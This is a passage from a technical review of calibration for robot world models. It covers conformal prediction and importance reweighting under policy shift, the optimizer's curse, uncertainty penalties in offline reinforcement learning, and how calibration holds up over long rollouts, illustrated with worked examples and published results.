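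A robot's choices can reduce coverage even when the robot has no effect on its surroundings. With the 85% sets, the planner enters the corridor only in the morning, when the set contains the true outcome on 80% of trips. This policy shift alone lowers coverage on the planner's own corridor trips below the guaranteed 85%.

An in-domain region would not help here, because mornings make up half of the calibration data. *Pixels to Proofs* also collects its calibration data from runs with varied starts and goals, which makes exchangeability more plausible but does not ensure it. In LUCID, the search for harmful transitions moves the simulated states away from the calibration data, and the paper acknowledges that this can weaken the guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, can correct some such shifts.

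Recalibrating on the planner's own trips can change what the planner does. Its corridor trips all take place in the morning, so the new prediction set includes "blocked". The planner then stops using the corridor, and the new calibration data describe trips the robot no longer makes.

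## Does calibration on recorded data hold for the policy a planner chooses?

Calibration is defined over a set of cases, and a planner's actions change that set. Suppose the building manager moves most deliveries to later in the day, so that 90% of the robot's corridor trips are now in the afternoon. The corridor is blocked on $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 56\%$ of these trips. Model A was perfectly calibrated on the log, but it still forecasts 40%, so it predicts an average of 8 minutes through the corridor when the actual average is 9.6. Model B stays calibrated because it forecasts 20% for morning trips and 60% for afternoon trips, which averages 56% over the new mix.

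The building stays the same in this policy shift, but A's forecast was an average of two rates, weighted by the proportions in the old log. The table gives the ECE of the four models under three schedules.

| | Log: half in the afternoon | 90% in the afternoon | 90% in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.165 |
| Model D | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

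A new policy can also make a bad model look better, as C and D show when most trips move to the morning.

B stays calibrated because its forecasts are right separately for mornings and afternoons, and the schedule changes only how many there are of each. B would lose calibration if the new policy used information that B lacks. In the earlier example where blockages come in runs, the corridor is blocked on only 10% of mornings that follow a clear one. If a planner used the previous morning's state to enter only on those mornings, B's 20% forecast would be double the actual rate. Calibration is guaranteed to hold under a new policy only if it holds within every group of cases that the policy might favour.

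### Reweighting the log

Mittal and Gupta show how to correct for the change without retraining the model. Each recorded case gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's dynamics appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

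The first factor compares how often each state occurs, and the second compares how often each policy takes the action there. In the corridor, an afternoon trip gets the weight $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and a morning trip gets 0.2. The log's 30 blocked afternoon trips count as 54 and its 10 blocked morning trips as 2, out of a total of 100, so the reweighted rate of blockage is 56%. An evaluator can therefore find A's error before the robot makes any trips on the new schedule. Without the weights, the evaluator would need about 40 new trips for a 16-point error to reach two standard errors.

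If both policies start from the same states, the first factor is 1 for the first action, and an engineer who knows both policies can compute the weight exactly. For later actions, the states that come up depend on earlier actions, so the engineer has to estimate how often each state occurs.

The same weights can repair prediction sets. Split conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives calibration case $i$ the share

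$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new case. The new case keeps the remaining share, with its unknown score treated as infinite. The radius is the smallest score at which the shares add up to the required coverage.

C's 85% sets contain only "clear" in the morning and both outcomes in the afternoon. If the share of morning trips rises to 90%, the sets contain the real outcome on only 82% of trips. Reweighting gives clear mornings 72% of the total weight, blocked mornings 18% and afternoons 10%. Morning sets that omit "blocked" would now leave coverage below 85%, so the radius grows and every set contains both outcomes. This restores coverage, but the sets no longer help the planner choose a route.

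When the weights are unknown, an engineer can estimate them with a classifier. The engineer mixes equal numbers of cases from the old log and the new policy, then trains the classifier to predict where each case came from. For an afternoon corridor trip, the correct probability that it came from the new policy is 64%. The weight is the odds, 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. This step needs only the new policy's states and actions, so it can begin before the outcomes are known.

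Learned weights are never exact. They are the correct weights for some slightly different distribution of cases, $\hat Q$, and the sets have the full coverage there. Moving from $\hat Q$ to the real distribution $Q$ can lower the probability of any event by at most their total variation distance, so

$$\text{coverage} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat Q).$$

### 192 transitions of a robot arm

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on DINO-WM, a released world model that predicts features of the next camera image from two earlier images and the robot's movements. They used 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka arm folding, picking and pushing objects, and left the model unchanged. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and the real image features.

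To create a shift, they ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved, then drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones. This was a demanding test because the model's errors were larger for large movements (correlation 0.80). Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The table shows how often sets built for 90% coverage contained the real outcome.

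| Strength of shift | Ordinary sets | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, ordinary sets had 55.0% coverage. Learned weights raised coverage to 90.9% and increased the average radius by about a third, from 0.94 to 1.28.

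The last column gives the effective sample size for the uncapped learned weights, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be equally informative. It falls from 500 to 73 because a few transitions with weights of up to 20 dominate the rest. The reported intervals imply that coverage varied between repetitions by about 5 percentage points at the strongest shift, compared with 1.6 without a shift. A single calibration at the strongest shift could easily give 85% coverage. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%, because the capped weights correspond to a different distribution of cases.

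The experiment shows clearly that a fixed model can lose its coverage when only the mix of actions changes. It is weaker evidence that learned weights will work for a planner, because no planner chose the actions. Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling 192 transitions, and used the same transitions for calibration and testing. Their classifier received the one feature that defined the shift and had the correct mathematical form, whereas an engineer would have to find the relevant features among thousands. Even with these advantages, the guarantee based on the classifier's error alone was only 66.5% at the strongest shift. The guarantee was 89.1% when based on the exact distance between the distributions, which is unknown on a real robot.

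Mittal and Gupta acknowledge two limits that matter especially for planning. The guarantee covers single steps, not whole plans, and it requires the old log to contain every kind of case the new policy reaches. If the planner finds a route through the loading bay that the robot has never taken, the old policy's probability for that route is zero, so no weight exists.

### Why planners choose overestimated plans

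Resampling by arm movement does not account for the model's errors, but a planner's choices depend on them. The planner compares predicted values, and a plan can have the highest predicted value because it is good or because the model overestimates its value.

Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model overestimates the plan with the highest predicted value by 0.85 standard deviations when there are 3 plans, about 2.5 when there are 100, and about 3.2 when there are 1,000. Each prediction was unbiased before the planner chose, but choosing the highest prediction favours positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

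When a model predicts some plans much more accurately than others, the optimizer's curse can lead to a worse decision as well as an optimistic estimate. A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the estimate and not in the decision, which is true in the example above because every choice there is equally good. Suppose instead that 50 familiar plans have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 50 unfamiliar plans have a true value of −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted value is about 1.1 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner chooses an unfamiliar plan more than nine times in ten, although all of them are worse. Researchers call this model exploitation.

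For a world model, the unfamiliar plans are those with states and actions that are rare in the log. The cross-entropy method worsens the problem because its later rounds search near any overestimated plan. Simulating the winning plan again with fresh random draws removes the effect of luck in the first 20 simulations, but not the model's errors, which recur in every simulation.

### When the overestimate disappears

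The effect shrinks when the plans differ in true value. In a correction to their paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give results for three plans whose true values are a fixed number of standard deviations of the error apart.

| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
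| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a fault in the simulation, the original paper reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at a distance of 1, which was too low. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly with distance than the paper first reported.

The overestimate also shrinks when plans share errors. If the model predicts that every plan will take one minute less than it does, the ranking stays the same. For equally good plans whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

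Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it with the predictions, and choose by the resulting averages. If the true values are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the corrected value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

Suppose $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. If a plan has a predicted value of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2, its corrected value is 0.6. If another has a predicted value of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, its corrected value is 1.6, so it now ranks higher. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the curse disappears, because the chosen plan is worth its corrected value on average, however many plans the planner compares.

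This remedy is a form of calibration. A model is calibrated if plans with a predicted value of 2.5 are worth 2.5 on average. The model of 100 equally good plans is unbiased, because its predictions for each plan average 0, the plan's true value. But it is badly calibrated, because a plan with a predicted value of 2.5 is still worth 0. The planner needs calibration over all the candidates it considers, but the log contains outcomes only for actions that the old policy took.

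### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Offline reinforcement learning makes this problem acute, because it trains a policy on a fixed log and never lets the policy correct the model by acting. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, answered with pessimism. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, usually by the disagreement within an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the overestimate that the model's error could cause, a policy's predicted value can't exceed its real value. These methods often also keep simulated runs short, a practice Lu and colleagues examined in a later study of the methods' design choices.

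Suppose that one afternoon five networks predict that the route through the untried loading bay will take 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 minutes. The mean is 5 minutes and the variance is 6.8. Without a penalty, the planner chooses this route over the long way, which takes 8 minutes. Now add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the variance. With $\lambda = 1$, the loading bay counts as 11.8 minutes and the planner avoids it, but with $\lambda = 0.25$ it counts as 6.7 minutes and the planner chooses it. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units, because variance is in squared minutes. If times were in seconds, $\lambda$ would have to be 60 times smaller to give the same choices.

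Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied the penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model has five prediction heads, and $u$ is the variance across the heads' mean predictions. They trained the model on records of an expert walking policy, then trained new policies inside it with different penalties.

With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under the real dynamics in the test, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. At 2.0 and above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, it learned to walk, and the rewards in the model agreed well with those in the test. The failures with weak penalties are a clear case of model exploitation, because the policies looked best where the model's predictions were wrong.

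In simulated tests with three robots and four kinds of log, the penalized method did better than versions without a penalty, especially at walking. Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy on about an hour of data recorded on the real robot and ran it on that robot. According to their appendix, however, the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning from the real data, partly because the records lacked contact signals. They suggest adding simulated data, but this would require the simulator that the method was meant to replace.

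Disagreement rose with prediction error in their tests, but they did not check whether its size matched the size of the error. A constant scale error would be harmless because $\lambda$ could compensate for it. But in Singh's study, discussed earlier, the correction needed for disagreement grew several times larger over long rollouts, so no single $\lambda$ would suit every horizon.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, presents a method without a world model that tries to set the scale of its disagreement penalty from data, by dividing the ensemble's disagreement by a conformal quantile of held-out errors. Without this scaling, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1, but the test used only one random seed. Upadhyay concludes that no single penalty weight suits every task. The two tasks cited as evidence don't show this, because a weight of 0 beat a weight of 1 on both (82.5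 against 77.4, and 58.1 against 13.7). Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IPD*, use disagreement as a filter instead of a penalty, adding simulated trajectories to the training data only if the networks agree closely enough about them.

### Planning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism is the right default. They describe it as choosing the policy $\pi$ with the best return $J$ under the worst plausible model $m$, and propose to average over the plausible models instead:

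$$\max_\pi \min_m J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb E_m\bigl[J(\pi,m)\bigr].$$

Their policy has a memory, so it can learn during use which of the models is right. In the loading-bay example, a pessimistic planner assumes the route takes 9 minutes and never uses it. A robot that tries the route once loses a minute if the route takes 9, but if it takes 4, the robot saves 4 minutes every afternoon from then on.

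Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The log covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty always plays that machine. Their agent briefly tries the second machine, then settles on whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent when the second machine is worse than the first, and much better when the second machine is better.

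Without a penalty, something else has to prevent overestimation. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts. To estimate the value of an action, their method adds up $H$ simulated rewards and then a learned value $Q$ for everything that follows:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q.$$

The learned value is the part most prone to overestimation, because training repeatedly pushes the policy towards actions with a high $Q$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after a 5-step rollout but less than 0.01 after 500 steps. The method uses disagreement among 100 networks as its measure of uncertainty, and stops a rollout when the disagreement exceeds the largest value found on the training data. On most tasks, a quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. With a stricter limit, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the training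 data, rollouts were shorter and the average score on the main set of simulated walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

The method, called NEUBAY, is competitive with the best pessimistic methods but does not beat them on average. It scored 80.1 against 83.6 on the main walking tasks, 64.7 against 73.3 on a second set, and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes. It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin.

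Whole methods differ in many ways, so a more useful test than comparing them is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and change nothing else. In this penalty, $\lambda$ multiplies the disagreement divided by its average on the recorded data. The scores for hand manipulation and mazes exclude tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
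| Walking, first set | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking, second set | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Hand manipulation | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty clearly lowers the average score, but the test favours the version without a penalty because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. The averages also hide large gains, such as a rise from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping dataset with a suitable penalty.

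### How the results fit together

The two groups seem to disagree, since removing the penalty left Li's robot unable to walk while NEUBAY works without one. Their values of $\lambda$ are not comparable, because one multiplies a variance and the other a rescaled standard deviation. The systems also differ in that NEUBAY uses 100 networks instead of five, stops uncertain rollouts and gives the policy a memory.

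The data may matter more than any of these. Li and colleagues tested different penalties on recordings of an expert, which cover few mistakes and few ways of recovering from them. NEUBAY is also weakest on such data. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage, compared with 5 of 7 with moderate coverage and 5 of 11 with low-quality data. On present evidence, it seems best to penalize uncertainty when the data are narrow or a failed trial could damage the robot, and to allow trials when the data are varied and mistakes do little harm. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

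Both groups chose important settings by testing policies in the target environment or in a simulator standing in for it. An engineer with only logged data can't do this and would probably get worse scores than the published ones. Neither group measured calibration on the states their policies reached, so it is unclear whether the penalties helped because pessimism is the right approach or because they compensated for badly scaled uncertainty estimates.

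Researchers could train one large ensemble on each of several logs, from narrow expert records to varied ones, and then train policies with and without a penalty for uncertainty. They would use the same rule for stopping rollouts in both cases and choose every setting from the log alone. They would then run each policy, record its real return and failures, and score the model's forecasts on the states it reached. Finally, they would use data from those states to correct the ensemble's spread and repeat the training. If the penalty no longer helped, its earlier benefit would have come mostly from compensating for poor calibration. If it still prevented failures on the narrow logs, that would support pessimism even with well-calibrated uncertainty.

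## Does one-step calibration survive long rollouts?

A planner that looks 20 steps ahead needs the right probabilities for step 20, but engineers usually check a world model one step at a time. A model can pass every one-step check and still give badly wrong probabilities at the end of a rollout.

Suppose a robot carries a different load on each run, and the load pulls it slightly to one side. At each step its sideways position changes by a drift, which stays constant during the run, plus fresh noise. The drift averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm across runs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The variance of one step's change is therefore $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$ cm². A model that treats all of this variance as fresh noise is perfectly calibrated one step ahead.

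Over $h$ steps, fresh noise partly cancels, so its variance grows in proportion to $h$. The drift pushes the same way at every step, so its variance grows in proportion to $h^2$. The model predicts a total variance of $1.25h$, but the true total is $h + 0.25h^2$.

| Steps ahead | Predicted variance | True variance | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 78% |
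| 10 | 12.5 | 35 | 67% |
| 20 | 25 | 120 | 55% |
| 100 | 125 | 2,600 | 28% |

At step 20, the model's 90% interval extends 8 cm to either side of the starting line. It would have to extend 18 cm to cover 90% of runs.

### Errors shared across steps

The model fails because the errors within one run share a component. The correlation between the errors at any two steps is only 0.2, which is easy to overlook, but 20 steps contain 190 pairs. Each pair adds twice its covariance of 0.25, or 0.5, so together they add 95 to the predicted variance of 25.

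Long forecasts can also be too wide, because a model may miss that errors cancel from one step to the next. Suppose the robot stands still and its position sensor has an independent error with a variance of 1 at each reading. The difference between any two readings has a variance of 2, however far apart they are. A model that adds an independent change with a variance of 2 at every step predicts a variance of 40 after 20 steps.

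The corridor has the same problem if blocked mornings come in runs, as in the earlier example where 60% of blocked mornings are followed by another. Model B forecasts 20% for every morning, which is the right overall rate. If a customer cancels after three blocked mornings in a row, B's rollouts underestimate the risk. They give any three consecutive mornings a $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, chance of all being blocked, while the true probability is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or 7.2%.

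A stronger one-step property would be enough. For a given sequence of actions, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_H \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} p(s_t \mid s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}).$$

If every forecast equals the true probability given the whole history, and the rollout adds each sampled state to that history, the rollout's probabilities are correct at any length. Calibration on average over recorded cases is a much weaker condition. A model with memory could estimate the drift from the run so far, but must also keep its remaining uncertainty consistent from step to step. After 16 observed steps, the variance of the drift estimate is 0.05. A model that treats this uncertainty as fresh noise at each step predicts a variance of 21 for the next 20 steps. The true variance is 40, so the model's 90% interval covers only 77% of outcomes.

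An evaluator can check for shared errors without running any rollouts by making one-step forecasts from recorded states, adding up the errors over 20 consecutive steps, and comparing the variance of these sums across runs with 20 times the variance of one error. In the drift example, the variance of the sums is 120, while 20 times the variance of one error is 25.

### States the model has never seen

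In a rollout, the model takes its own predictions as inputs instead of recorded states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that small errors feed back into later predictions, and considers the problem especially serious where objects make contact or the future can branch. It lists several remedies but concludes that none eliminates the problem.

How fast errors grow depends on the dynamics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough bound of $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ on the error after $H$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step error and $L > 1$ is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two states. With a one-step error of 1 mm and $L = 1.1$, the bound is about 67 mm after 20 steps and nearly 140 metres after 100. Real errors are usually far smaller than this worst-case bound. If each step shrinks differences by a tenth instead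 of magnifying them, the total error never exceeds 10 mm.

The bound assumes that the one-step error stays below $\epsilon$ everywhere the rollout goes, but a test on recorded states can't establish this. Suppose a model of a walking robot assigns a 1% probability at every step to an impossible pose in which a foot is below the floor. The calibration error for that event is only 0.01, and the log score is about 0.01 worse per step. Yet 63% of 100-step rollouts contain the pose, and the training data has no examples of what should follow it.

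Ni and colleagues ran 200 rollouts per test without any cutoff. Some of their models lacked layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values on a stable scale. When trained on data from random actions, these models stayed stable in rollouts with random actions, but their errors exploded when the actions came from better policies. Layer normalization prevented this, though a bounded error can still be much larger than the uncertainty the model predicts.

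Another remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts, so that it learns to predict from imperfect inputs. Singh rebuilt the four-legged robot's world model and compared this method with training on one-step targets. Across 20 trajectories from ten episodes withheld from training, the model trained on one-step targets had 5.9 times as much error after 368 steps as the model trained on its own rollouts, and it did worse on every episode. It was slightly more accurate one step ahead on short windows, although this advantage appeared in only six of the ten episodes. An engineer who chose between the models by one-step error could therefore pick the one that is much worse over long rollouts.

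A well-calibrated model's error can grow over a rollout, as long as its predicted uncertainty grows to match. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a world model for quadrotor flight, divides the rollout error at each horizon by the error of predictions made from recorded states. This ratio measures how much the error increases when the model is fed its own outputs, but chance alone can raise it. When the only source of error is fresh noise at each step, even a perfect model has a ratio of about 4.5 after 20 steps. In the drift example, the ratio is 9.8. Detecting miscalibration requires comparing the error at each horizon with the spread the model predicted for that horizon.

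### Moment matching in PILCO

A method can predict that spread only if it carries uncertainty from one step to the next. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) included model uncertainty in long-term planning so that a robot could learn from only a few trials. It uses a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for the change in state at every input. The variance is typically larger far from the data.

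The difficulty is that after one step the input is itself uncertain. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes how PILCO handles this by moment matching:

1. Start with a bell curve for the current state and the action the policy would take.
2. Compute the exact mean and covariance of the next state, averaging over every state the bell curve allows.
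3. Replace the true distribution of the next state, which can have any shape, by a bell curve with that mean and covariance.
4. Use this bell curve as the input for the next step.

The result is a formula for a policy's expected cost, with no sampling noise. PILCO improves its policy by following gradients, so *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) counts the formula's smoother gradients as an advantage over simulating individual futures.

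One weakness is that the matched bell curve has only one peak. If a robot is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or the right, the curve peaks at the pillar. The other weakness is the one in the drift example. Course slides from the University of Toronto (2016) point out that PILCO treats model uncertainty as noise that is uncorrelated over time. If a Gaussian process had a variance of 0.25 for an unknown constant drift, PILCO would add 1.25 to the predicted variance at every step and reach 25 at step 20, even though the drift can't change between steps.

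### One ensemble member per particle

PETS simulates individual futures, called particles, so it can represent a robot passing on either side of the pillar. Chua and colleagues compared two ways of assigning the five networks to these particles. In TS1, each particle draws a new network at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole rollout.

Suppose the load never changes but the log is too short to determine its drift, so the networks' estimates of the drift have a standard deviation of 0.5. Under TS1, a particle receives a different drift at each step, and these largely cancel, so the variance at step 20 is 25, the same as for the miscalibrated model. Under TS∞, a particle keeps the same drift throughout, and the variance is 120.

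TS∞ also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance among particles that share a network averages 20 and comes from chance. The variance between the networks' average positions is 100 and comes from uncertainty about the true dynamics. With only five networks, however, the estimate of this second variance has a standard deviation of about 70.

Keeping the same network doesn't help if all the networks learn the same wrong description. In the original example, the drift varied between runs. If all five networks were trained on many runs but had no memory, they would learn an average drift of zero and a noise variance of 1.25, and both versions would predict 25. The model needs either the run's history or an explicit hidden variable that stays fixed during a rollout.

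In the tests by Chua and colleagues, the choice of model affected reward more than the method of carrying uncertainty forward. Moment matching, one such method, was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on harder ones such as HalfCheetah. These rewards don't show that the rollouts were calibrated, because the planner replanned from an observed state after every action, so errors late in a rollout may have mattered little. Such errors matter far more for a policy trained entirely on long simulated rollouts.

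The way a program combines its networks can also remove most of the predicted uncertainty. Singh found that the released code for Li and colleagues' model gives every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input. In the drift example, the networks would then disagree by 0.5 cm at every step, while the drift's contribution to the error at step 20 has a standard deviation of 10 cm. On the released model, only 4.6% of real values fell within one predicted standard deviation at 100 steps, against a target of 68%. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, this share rose to 33%.

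The remaining gap has at least two likely causes. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal. For Singh's own models, coverage at 100 steps was 42% with five networks of this kind and 48% with three separately trained ones. The measured spread also leaves out chance. The code predicts a variance for it, but the training loss is smallest when that variance is zero, the same flaw that Voelcker and colleagues found in losses for value prediction.

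### Calibration by rollout depth in patient records

Few studies report calibration separately for each rollout depth. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) did so for hospital patients. They trained on the records of 239,770 patients and held out another 29,971 for validation and 29,971 for testing. Each step covers six hours. The state contains vital signs, laboratory results and demographics, and the actions are five classes of medication, such as antibiotics and sedatives.

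The model predicts a single next latent state without a probability. A separate classifier uses that state to estimate the chance of an event, such as sepsis or admission to intensive care. Lee and colleagues corrected the classifier's output with Platt scaling on the validation patients, then measured ECE on the test patients for rollouts of 1 to 10 steps, or 6 to 60 hours. Calibration was best when the model started from observed data and predicted one step. ECE generally rose with rollout length, although the reliability curves stayed broadly close to the diagonal.

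The classifiers kept most of their ability to rank patients when they used simulated states instead of observed ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure of ranking where higher is better, was 0.410 with both for intensive care. For sepsis, it was 0.307 with simulated states and 0.321 with observed ones. A rollout can remain useful for deciding which patients to examine first even as the risks it predicts become less accurate.

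The trend may not come entirely from the rollouts. The study's general protocol drops patients after the event occurs or when they are no longer at risk, so deeper rollouts may cover fewer and different patients. A smaller sample raises ECE even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. It is also unclear whether the study used one Platt correction for all depths or a separate one for each. Separate corrections would hide part of the deterioration. A fair comparison would use the same patients at every depth and report the ECE expected from chance alone.

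### Where to stop a rollout

A simple way to handle unreliable long rollouts is to stop them early. A widely used method from 2019 lengthens rollouts on a fixed schedule as the model improves. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue that no single length suits every state, because a model is never equally accurate everywhere. Their method, MACURA, stops a rollout based on the model's uncertainty in the states it reaches. They report substantial gains in data efficiency and performance on simulated robots. The NEUBAY method of Ni and colleagues, discussed earlier, uses the same kind of cutoff.

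Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied a cutoff while training the world model itself. They used about 6 million transitions from a simulated ANYmal D and an ensemble of five prediction heads. Each training rollout ran for 4 to 32 steps and stopped early if the heads' disagreement passed a threshold. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase. The table gives the error on held-out data, averaged over three runs, and the number of simulated steps needed to match the 32-step accuracy of the first method.

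| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The cutoff saved 72% of the simulated steps and gave the lowest error over 160 steps. The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the best of the three over 32 steps and the worst over 160, so even a 32-step test would have led to the wrong choice of model for long rollouts.

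These results don't show that the threshold measures reliability. Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them without measuring uncertainty, and the resulting model was just as accurate. They conclude that the gain comes from gradually lengthening the rollouts, a schedule the uncertainty estimate produces automatically. They state that the threshold has no coverage guarantee and suggest replacing it with a conformal quantile from held-out rollouts. Policies trained in the two kinds of model showed no clear difference.

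Disagreement is still a sensible signal for choosing a cutoff, because that only requires ranking the errors by size. On the released model, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100 steps, better than counting steps. But an engineer who needs a stated accuracy must also know how large the errors are. Suppose the robot in the drift example must know its position to within 5 cm with 90% probability. The correct limit is 4 steps, but the miscalibrated model would allow 7, and at step 7 the predicted position is within 5 cm of the true one only 75% of the time.

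Stopping a rollout early also leaves later events unmodelled. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that these events still affect any decision whose consequences lie beyond the reliable horizon. A planner that stops after 4 steps can't predict a collision at step 10 unless something else, such as a learned value function, accounts for it. The engineer then has to check that component as well.

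### Scoring whole trajectories

A trajectory's one-step log scores add up to the log score of the whole trajectory under the model's rollouts, as long as the rollouts sample one state at a time from its forecasts. In the drift example, the total over a 20-step run averages 30.6 for the miscalibrated model and 29.3 for the correct one (lower is better). This difference of 1.3 typically makes the recorded path almost four times as probable under the correct model, but it is only 0.07 per step, which is easy to overlook in a table of one-step averages. About 17 runs are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. An evaluator should therefore report the total over the planner's horizon as well as the average per step.

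If the program replaces each distribution with a bell curve or feeds back an average, the sum no longer describes the rollouts, and the evaluator has to score the simulated futures themselves. The energy score can treat a whole trajectory as one long vector, although it responds only weakly to wrong dependence between steps. It is often more informative to reduce each trajectory to the number the planner uses, such as the total reward or the smallest distance to an obstacle, and apply the CRPS or a PIT histogram to that number. For the position at step 20, the CRPS is 6.8 cm for the miscalibrated model and 6.2 cm for the correct one.

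If the plan fails when any step goes wrong, the evaluator should also check joint coverage over the steps, as described earlier for prediction sets.

### A test at the planner's own horizon

Testing calibration over long rollouts first requires enough independent trajectories. The data Singh used contain 10,000 time steps from ten 20-second episodes, which yield only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The two episodes withheld from one set of models yield four. With four trajectories, a two-sided exact sign test cannot give a p-value below 1/8, so no result can be statistically significant. With 20, an estimate of 90% coverage at the last step has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take 225 independent trajectories.

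The runs must also be new to the model. Singh compared the ratio of error to predicted spread on training and withheld episodes and found no clear difference one step ahead. At 100 steps, the ratio on training episodes was 0.65 times the ratio on withheld ones, so a test on training data would have made the long forecasts look better than they were.

Details of the recording matter too. The released evaluation code paired each state with an action one step out of date, which raised the one-step error by 55%. The file also didn't mark episode boundaries, so 352 of its 9,961 windows joined two unrelated runs. Because the data omit the robot's commanded walking speed, Singh couldn't compute the reward or test the model's predictions of it.

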